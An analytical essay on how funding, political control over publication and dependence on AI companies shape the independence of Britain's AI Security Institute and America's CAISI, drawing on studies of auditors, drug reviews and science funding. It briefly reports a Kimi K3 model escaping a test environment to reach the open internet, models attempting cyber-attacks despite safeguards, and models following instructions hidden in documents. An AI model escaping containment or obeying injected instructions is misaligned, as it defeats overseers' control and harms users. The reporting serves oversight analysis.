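Ministers can change an institute's remit much faster than its specialists can become useful in a new field. The economist Kyle Myers studied this problem in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) using data from the NIH, which usually lets scientists propose their own topics but sometimes invites applications on a subject it chooses. Myers estimated that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to attract scientists to invitations that differed even slightly from their previous work. But the invitations also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

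The finding applies only loosely to an AI safety institute. Myers studied academics who could ignore an invitation and apply for something else, whereas an institute's managers can assign staff to a new subject. The difficulty of switching would then show up as slower work or resignations. Switching may also be easier than in biology, because engineers who have built software to test a model for one ability can often adapt it to test for another, though expertise in toxins or police investigations is much harder to acquire.

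The British and American governments both seem to have recognised that new work needs people with the right expertise. Britain set up its criminal misuse team with the Home Office, which already knew about crime, and NIST asked for new posts for specialists in cyber operations. A new priority with its own money and staff need not displace older work. Without extra money it would have to, and the budget documents would not show what staff had stopped doing.

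### When money arrives late

Uncertain funding can also drive people away. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt, Perlman and colleagues, 2024) studied American laboratories that depended on a single NIH research grant. It linked university payroll records to tax and earnings data and compared people whose laboratory's funding stopped for more than 30 days with those whose funding continued.

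A funding interruption raised the probability that someone was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of those people appeared to have left the country permanently. Among those who kept working in the United States, people from the interrupted laboratories earned about 20% less than the others. The losses were largest for trainees and other junior staff. Because the delays usually did not reflect the quality of the work, the study is better evidence about the effects of instability than a comparison of successful and failed applicants would be.

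CAISSI's position is less severe. Its staff are federal employees, and a stopgap law normally lets an agency keep spending at about the previous year's rate, so the law's main effect is to prevent growth. The centre can hardly promise jobs to 34 people while Congress is still deciding whether to fund them, and good candidates may take other offers in the meantime. NIST had already assumed that vacancies would limit the centre to the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. If the stopgap lasts until March, the centre will find it hard to produce eight reports in 2027, even if Congress then grants the whole request.

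AISI's employees are also in demand elsewhere, so in a funding gap the institute might lose staff faster than a university laboratory would. Its multi-year funding pledge reduces this risk because managers can plan beyond the next vote. But this protection depends on ministers keeping to the plan, and a later Chancellor can reopen a spending review.

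## Reporting lines, appointments and control over publication

A government can change what an institute does without changing its budget, by replacing the director, putting a different official in charge or deciding which findings to publish. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors in about three months, and the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing reviews of AI models. The British government moved AISI into an office that serves the prime minister, and four months later AISI's directors sent him a blunt warning that he asked them to publish. Research on other public bodies suggests that legal protection and autonomy help, but neither AI institute has much legal protection.

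### Legal protection and independence in practice

A law can protect an agency, for example by giving its head a fixed term that ministers cannot cut short. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) found that the legal independence of regulatory agencies was an important predictor of their independence in practice. The strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change of policy also mattered.

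Independence in practice is hard to measure. Researchers who study central banks often use the turnover of governors, especially soon after a change of government, because politicians who want control tend to replace people they dislike. Low turnover is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that directors are independent or that they never annoy ministers.

The link between law and practice may not be entirely causal, since governments that write strong protections into law may be those that would have left their agencies alone anyway. Regulators also issue licences and fines, so companies and courts have reasons to care whether regulators act fairly. An AI safety institute that only tests and advises has fewer outsiders with a reason to defend its independence.

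### Autonomy and competition

The best-known study of autonomy in research, *The Governance and Performance of Universities* (Aghion et al., 2010), surveyed universities in Europe and the United States about matters such as who controls budgets, hiring and pay. It used the answers to build one index of autonomy and another of competition. Universities with higher scores tended to produce more research.

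Successful universities may win more freedom because of their success, so Aghion and colleagues also looked for changes in funding unrelated to a university's quality. In the United States, a state's universities may get more money when one of its politicians joins a committee that controls spending. The researchers used such political changes to estimate the effect of extra money, and found that it led to more patents and publications at universities that were more autonomous and faced more competition.

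This is stronger causal evidence than a simple comparison of universities, but it measures the quantity of research and cannot show whether autonomous scientists are more willing to publish bad news. It does suggest that autonomy is less productive without competition. AISI has no rival for its budget, but outside researchers can check and criticise what it publishes. A government that stops an institute from publishing also removes this check.

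### What American government scientists have reported

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists about political interference several times. In 2007 it sent questionnaires to nearly 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency, and 1,586 replied. Of these, 889 said they had personally experienced at least one kind of interference in the previous five years, such as selective use of data or edits that changed a document's meaning.

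People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share was probably below the 56% among those who replied. But even if none of the others had experienced interference, 16% of everyone who received a questionnaire would have. That is enough to show that the problem was real, though the total includes both mild and serious cases. A 2018 survey went to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies, but only about 7% answered, so it is a much less reliable measure of how common interference was.

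The surveys also describe the kinds of pressure officials apply. An official who wants a different result rarely needs to forbid a study, because delaying it or rewriting its summary may be enough. Outsiders who look only for cancelled projects will therefore miss much of the interference.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days as head of CAISI. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, later wrote in a letter that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Whatever the motive, a director whom the government can remove within a week has little protection when a finding is unwelcome.

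*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, in the newsletter Transformer, named Chris Fall as the expected replacement. The centre was still publishing after the change, and on 1 May it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described it as a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. According to a letter by Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency were to run a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities and decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.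 CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, so none of the three officials was in charge of it.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd cited this article for the claim that officials had told the centre to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. He asked the White House to let the centre keep working with the security agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". Members of Congress were therefore asking about the halt before August, when the Associated Press says the questions began.

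Fall left in July after about three months. Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, but also cited reports that the White House had forced out Fall and Burns. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre.

On 13 August Khanna wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who was formally responsible for the centre, asking him to explain the departures, the reported ban on publishing assessments, and the removal of documents about testing agreements with companies. Budd had written to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Both relied on press reports of the ban, and neither quoted a written order, so it was unclear even to members of Congress who had made the decision.

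In November the Associated Press reported that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The evidence for this arrangement is therefore weaker than for the departures, which nobody disputes.

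An informal reporting line would not appear on an organisation chart. The centre was still part of NIST, and NIST's director still ran it, so a measure of independence based on its legal position would have given the same result in January and November.

### What stopped and what continued

The Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad.

| Output | What happened | Source |
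|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published on 1 May | Budd |
| Reviews of frontier models in general | Officials reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing them | Budd, citing the Wall Street Journal |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with AISI | Published in July | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
| Results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Reportedly missing from recent evaluations by August | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
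| Documents about testing agreements with companies | Reportedly removed by August | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
| Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Published for comment in November | NIST |

The centre seems to have stopped publishing most reviews of particular models but continued to publish guidance. The clearest exception is the assessment of Kimi K3. It was a joint project with AISI, which could presumably have published its own results, so withholding the American version would have achieved less. It also covered a foreign model's cyber abilities, which suited the centre's remit.

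There is no good evidence that the centre stopped testing models. It may have continued and passed its findings to security agencies, in which case the government would have lost little information. The public and outside researchers would have lost much more, because they could no longer compare the centre's results with their own or point out errors in its methods.

The halt is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own budget request, in which it promised Congress eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 in return for more money. If the instruction remains in force, the centre could complete the reports and still miss its target. It would therefore have a strong reason to choose subjects that officials were willing to let it publish.

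### The argument for secrecy

There are serious reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. A report on a flaw in a model's safeguards could be dangerous until the developer has fixed it. Secret tests also stay useful for longer, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Budd accepted part of this case, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that foreign governments might steal American technology or feed AI systems corrupted data.

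The argument is stronger for the details of a test than for its conclusions. In the spring, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, as Transformer reported. An attacker might learn from this which model to use, though anyone who follows the subject could probably work that out. A company's security staff would learn that they had less time to improve their defences.

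Publication can also warn people about a model that its developer can no longer recall, such as the open-weight Kimi K3. In July AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks in their tests. In August, according to Khanna, the model escaped from another test environment and reached the open internet. The July assessment had given its readers at least some reason to be careful.

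Khanna's complaint about the missing results on propaganda is hard to answer with the security arguments that apply to cyber-attacks, because a hacker gains nothing from knowing that a Chinese model repeats the Communist Party's claims. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The July assessment was only preliminary, so the centre may have left propaganda out for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of staff.

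An institute that cannot publish will also find it harder to hire specialists who expect to return to a university or company, because they need to show other people what they have done. Its staff will get less criticism of their work from people outside government.

### AISI moves to the centre of government

AISI had close ties to prime ministers before it moved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer.

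In July, Andy Burnham's government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Within that department, a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet combines Burnham's own staff with the officials who support the cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), this office is responsible for AISI and contains a new AI Taskforce.

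The taskforce has a very different job from AISI. It is meant to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity", and it leads on getting the public sector to use AI. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The announcement set out reporting lines for the taskforce but not for AISI's director. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

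The arrangement lets AISI warn the people who are about to install a model in a benefits office if it discovers that the model follows malicious instructions hidden in documents. But the same discovery could delay a project that the prime minister wants. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The comparison is imperfect because AISI cannot stop a project, so its findings matter only if someone acts on them.

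The move also complicated parliamentary scrutiny. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI, and on 7 September it complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The delay may have occurred because AISI was changing departments at the time. The committee has continued to examine AI, and *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and weak protection for whistleblowers. But the committee's formal job is to examine the business department and its associated bodies, which do not include AISI.

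### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's director of research, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. At the prime minister's request, AISI published it the next day, while he was giving evidence to a committee of senior MPs. The government also published the letter, titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

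The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it had begun. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

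AISI had measurements to support part of this warning. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. This length had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five. Doubling every eight months would make the tasks nearly three times as long in a year, while doubling every five months would make them more than five times as long. These figures concern cyber-attacks, so they are only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

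The letter is a good sign of AISI's candour. The government wanted AI to drive economic growth, but AISI's directors told its head that nobody could yet show how to keep the strongest systems safe. They did not hide their uncertainty to make the warning more persuasive. AISI's *Technical primer*, a longer explanation published the same day, acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

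The letter's release is still a fairly easy test, because Burnham chose to publish it and its message supported his plans. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a campaign for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The warnings that journalists quoted concern the companies and their technology, not the government's own use of AI. A letter criticising the taskforce's plans would have been harder for him to publish.

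AISI has also disclosed an incident of its own, through written ministerial statement HCWS314 on 7 September. This is in some ways better evidence of candour than a warning about another organisation's problem, because the institute may lose trust and money by admitting its own. But ministers issue such statements, so the disclosure is better evidence of what the government was prepared to tell Parliament than of what AISI's staff could have published without permission.

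### Influence and pressure

Supporters of a close link with the head of government can point to the response to the letter. Within a day the prime minister had quoted it to Parliament. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. An institute several layers down in a ministry would have struggled to get a warning so far so quickly. In the United States, some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

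The evidence on whether an institute's place in government affects its funding is mixed. The Treasury promised AISI extra funds three months after AISI moved, but it had made a much larger pledge in 2025, when AISI still belonged to DSIT. The American administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget months before the reported arrangement with the White House. Ministers who care about AI security can fund an institute wherever it sits in government.

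Influence also takes up staff time. The people who draft standards for a summit may be the same specialists who would otherwise look for risks that current tests miss, and a prime minister's deadline is harder to postpone than an exploratory project. Summit work may be a good use of a few months, but over several years it could shift AISI from identifying dangers towards producing whatever the next international meeting requires.

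The critics whom the Associated Press interviewed feared that officials would alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. How likely this is depends heavily on what the country's leader already thinks. Burnham wants international controls on AI, so a finding that a model is dangerous strengthens his case. Trump has made beating China in AI a priority. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president. A similar warning from the American centre would contradict the president, whom it was meant to inform.

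The timing of events limits how far reporting lines can explain what the institutes publish. The reported order to stop publishing came in June, and in November the Associated Press described the informal link to the White House as recent. The link therefore probably did not cause the halt, although both may reflect the same wish for control. In Britain, AISI published its findings on GPT-5.5 before it left DSIT, so the move cannot explain its willingness to describe dangerous abilities in public.

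The two cases also cannot show whether legal protection would have helped, because neither institute had it. The US government might have respected a fixed term for the director, or it might have kept the director and moved the sensitive tests to the NSA anyway. A change of leader with everything else unchanged would be a better test of the reporting line. Britain changed its prime minister in 2026, but Burnham moved AISI in the same month he took office, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

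## Dependence on the companies being tested

AI companies can also influence an AI safety institute, because they decide whether it sees a model before release. A tester that needs a company's money, access or goodwill has a reason to soften its findings or avoid awkward subjects. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in India, where pollution auditors made far fewer false reports once factories no longer chose and paid them. AISI is less exposed because taxpayers fund it, but it depends on companies for early access. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors will be in much the same position as the Indian auditors whom factories chose and paid.

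### Why an honest tester might hold back

A tester can please a company without lying, by studying a subject on which the company will do well, describing a weakness mildly, or holding back a report until after the product launch. Fraunhofer's institutes have an obvious reason to please companies, because contract income raises their core grants. An institute that needs companies only for access also has a reason to please them, though it is less obvious.

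Suppose a company lets an institute test ten models each year before their release, and the institute finds something embarrassing in the first. Suppose also that each early test is worth one unit to the public and publishing the finding in full is worth two. If there is a 10% chance that the company will respond by withholding the other nine models, the expected loss is 0.9 units, so the institute should publish in full. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 2.7 units, and a director who cared only about public safety might tone the report down.

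These numbers are invented, but they show that an institute could soften a report without being corrupt. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the institute's credibility, since readers who learn that it tones down its reports will have less reason to believe the favourable ones. A legal right to test models would remove most of the problem, because the company could no longer retaliate by withholding its models.

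Companies and testers also share some interests. A developer usually wants to know about a flaw before criminals find it, so it may welcome a frank private report and object only to publication. An AI safety institute is therefore likely to face more pressure over what it publishes than over how carefully it tests.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the normal system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

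The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify those who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

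Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants between the old system and a new one that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
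- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reported readings with independent ones. The table shows the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit.

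| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' figures for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A figure just inside the limit kept the plant out of trouble and was more believable than a very low one. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39%, still well above the 14% in the repeat readings, so some auditors were probably still making up results.

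Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution and fewer readings within the limit at the plants under the new terms. This suggests that the terms changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the trial did not simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while air pollution fell less, and that drop could have been due to chance. Capping a few very high readings in the comparison group reduces the overall difference to 0.14 or 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

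Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so an honest report exposed them to the most severe punishment.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial shows that the four changes worked together, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

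There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, and the evidence for the repeat readings is weaker still. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked seemed to report more accurately at plants in the old system too, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings as well.

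The researchers also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A higher fee would achieve little if a plant could still secretly pay the auditor extra and nobody checked the readings. Repeat readings would be less effective if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. A government that copied only the random assignment could not expect an 80% fall in false reports. The trial also did not test a levy on companies, because the central fund consisted of money raised for the study.

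Repeat readings are the easiest practice for AI safety institutes to adopt. A second team can rerun a standard test on the same model if it has the same access and settings. An exploratory project would be much harder to check this way, since two competent teams might reasonably look for different things.

The effect on pollution may carry over less well to AISI. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could act on an honest report, and about a tenth of them had had their electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the trial. AISI can publish a finding or warn ministers but cannot fine a company, so honest reports may change companies' behavior less.

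### Drug reviews and deadlines

A public regulator can also depend on the companies it assesses. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge companies fees for reviewing their new drugs. The money helped pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug for sale, and it cannot take the drug to a more lenient reviewer, so the main danger is that the FDA will rush its reviews to meet the target dates.

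Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined this danger in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that since the fees began, approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of these would be. The estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and the data were consistent with an odds ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 28. Drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive the FDA's most serious safety warning.

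FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. They said that the data contained errors and that the link was no longer significant after these were corrected. Carpenter's team reran the analysis and reported that the pattern was weaker but still present. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that this may happen because deadlines cut short the discussions at the end of a review.

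The two sides agree that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions but disagree about whether the decisions got worse. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so end up near the deadline anyway. But the comparison group included reviews that overran, which should contain some of the hardest cases. A link between the deadlines and worse decisions is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

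Faster reviews also have large benefits. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had cost no more than about 56,000 years of life. On those figures, the system was worthwhile even if the deadlines caused some mistakes. The estimate of harm is incomplete, because it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market.

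Deadlines could harm an AI safety institute's testing without much benefit to the public. When a company shares a model before release, it also chooses the release date, so the institute has to finish its tests by then or publish afterwards. AISI cannot hold up a release, so testing faster would not bring a useful model to the public any sooner, but it might mean missing a danger.

### Favourable results without false data

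Medical research provides the best evidence on how a sponsor's interests can affect a study that seems well conducted. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, combined earlier comparisons of studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

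The sponsored studies seemed no less careful than the others. They did about as well on most standard checks for bias and somewhat better on blinding (hiding from patients or doctors who received which treatment), but their conclusions agreed less often with their results. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they already expect to succeed, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. However, without falsifying any data, a sponsor can get a good result by comparing its drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a strong one.

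AI tests have similar weak points. A company may supply an early version of a model, limit how many questions testers can ask, or leave on safeguards that a determined attacker could remove. An institute could then follow its methods carefully and still underestimate what the model can do. Institutes should therefore report what access they had along with the score.

### What the access agreements give the institutes

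In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out.

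The US government has since confirmed its preference for voluntary testing. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had placed requirements on developers. Trump's June 2026 order left testing voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Early access is valuable partly because companies can provide things that ordinary customers never see. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for tests it ran with its American counterpart. If a company stopped cooperating, AISI could still test its models after release, as any customer can, but the tests would come later and be less thorough.

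In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to a closer partnership with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications and joint work between staff. The first subjects were ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effect of AI on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would also share its proprietary models.

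This research agreement was part of a wider deal between the company and DSIT, AISI's parent ministry at the time. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) combines security with the government's plans for economic growth, and DSIT described it as voluntary and not legally binding, with no financial commitments. Five months earlier, the ministry had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025), a partnership to speed up growth. Officials who hoped these companies would invest in Britain had a reason to avoid quarrels with them, even if AISI's own staff did not care about the investment.

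The partnership gives AISI data that it could not get elsewhere, which is a good reason for it. But a joint paper needs the agreement of both partners, so Google DeepMind's researchers could avoid a paper that would embarrass the company by proposing a different project, without the company having to suppress anything. Any influence is more likely to affect which subjects are studied than to alter the results.

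### How companies can withdraw

Because the agreements are voluntary, a company can stop sharing its models without breaking the law. Jones (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without first sending it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

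Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The reason given was that they were "American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

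The episode showed how little AISI could do, because its access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies. The White House objected to who would test the models first, and nothing in its reported explanation suggests that it was punishing AISI for a critical report. The episode is therefore good evidence that access is fragile, but it does little to show whether companies use access to influence findings.

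### Has access changed what AISI reports?

There is no public case of AISI softening a finding to keep a company's goodwill, and there is some evidence that it doesn't avoid unwelcome subjects. For example, it published its findings on GPT-5.5's hacking ability even though it wanted early access to OpenAI's next models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of how AISI and the American centre helped them find and fix weaknesses.

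The companies' accounts are weaker evidence than AISI's own reports, because the companies decided what to include. A company may gladly describe a weakness it has repaired, since this makes it look responsible. Disclosing a weakness it could not repair would be a better test of whether it tolerates unfavorable findings.

The Gujarat trial is also a reason to be cautious about the lack of known cases. People there suspected that the audits were unreliable, but nobody knew how unreliable until an independent team repeated the readings. Similarly, an outsider reading AISI's published reports would struggle to tell if it had left out an important paragraph.

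Researchers could look for bias by comparing AISI's reports on companies that give it early access with its reports on those that do not, such as the Chinese developers of open-weight models. They could check whether AISI ran the same tests, how long it took to publish, and whether it described similar scores more mildly. A difference would not prove favouritism, since early access also gives a company time to fix problems before publication. But if the tests and model versions were the same and only the wording differed, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

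### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Many of AISI's specialists came from industry. The institute says its early recruits included senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has attracted top specialists despite paying less than private companies.

The lower pay is a possible source of bias, because someone who expects to return to a company in two years may not want to make enemies there. Former colleagues may also share assumptions, for example that a certain kind of safeguard is good enough. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Bazerman and others, who argued that even honest auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's affairs.

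Former employees know where a company's tests are likely to be weak. A record of finding serious flaws may also help them get their next job, because companies need that skill. It is therefore unclear whether hiring from industry makes an institute's testing weaker or stronger. In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved differently when their terms changed, which suggests that how testers are paid and how their work is checked can matter more than their background. An institute that banned recruits from industry would lose much of its expertise, and nobody has yet measured the harm the ban would prevent.

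### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will give it £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

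The companies could therefore provide two-thirds of the headline sum. That share probably overstates what they give up, because a credit is worth its full price to the customer but may cost the company much less to honour. It may also understate how much the lab depends on them, because switching to another company's model could be expensive and each company can decide whether to renew its credits.

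The conflict of interest is milder than the one in Gujarat, because the lab's main job is to use the companies' models, and AISI remains responsible for testing them. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and it will have two main suppliers instead of one. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company, will also offer models or expertise. If one supplier became difficult, the lab could turn to another.

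The conflict would become more serious if the lab's scientists discovered that a partner's model could help someone make a dangerous virus. They would be well placed to notice this, and the lab's research will cover biological risks that AI makes worse. They would then have to report a danger in a product their experiments depended on. Letting them report it directly to AISI would help, because AISI does not rely on the credits. HM Treasury called the companies' contribution a "vote of confidence" in Britain, and officials who see it that way may be reluctant to hear bad news about the donors.

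### Auditors hired by AI companies

The United States is taking a different approach to outside checks. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines after its AI task force had met the six companies (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

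Each company is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its technical safety controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

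The table compares the accord with the other ways of testing companies or their products.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays the tester | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Not legally |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Not legally |
| US drug reviews | The law | Congress and the companies | Not if it wants to sell the drug |
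| AISI's tests before release | The government | The government | Yes |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Yes, because the pledge is voluntary |

A company that can choose its auditor can often find a lenient one, even if most auditors are strict. If one in five is lenient and a company considers ten before hiring one, the chance that at least one of the ten is lenient is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Random assignment would give the company a lenient auditor only 20% of the time. The company does not need to bribe anyone, and the other auditors can all be honest.

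The AI companies' auditors will probably be more careful than those in Gujarat. Large audit firms have reputations to protect, and journalists and politicians will closely watch six famous clients. A company that wants to reassure investors or customers also has a reason to choose a trusted auditor.

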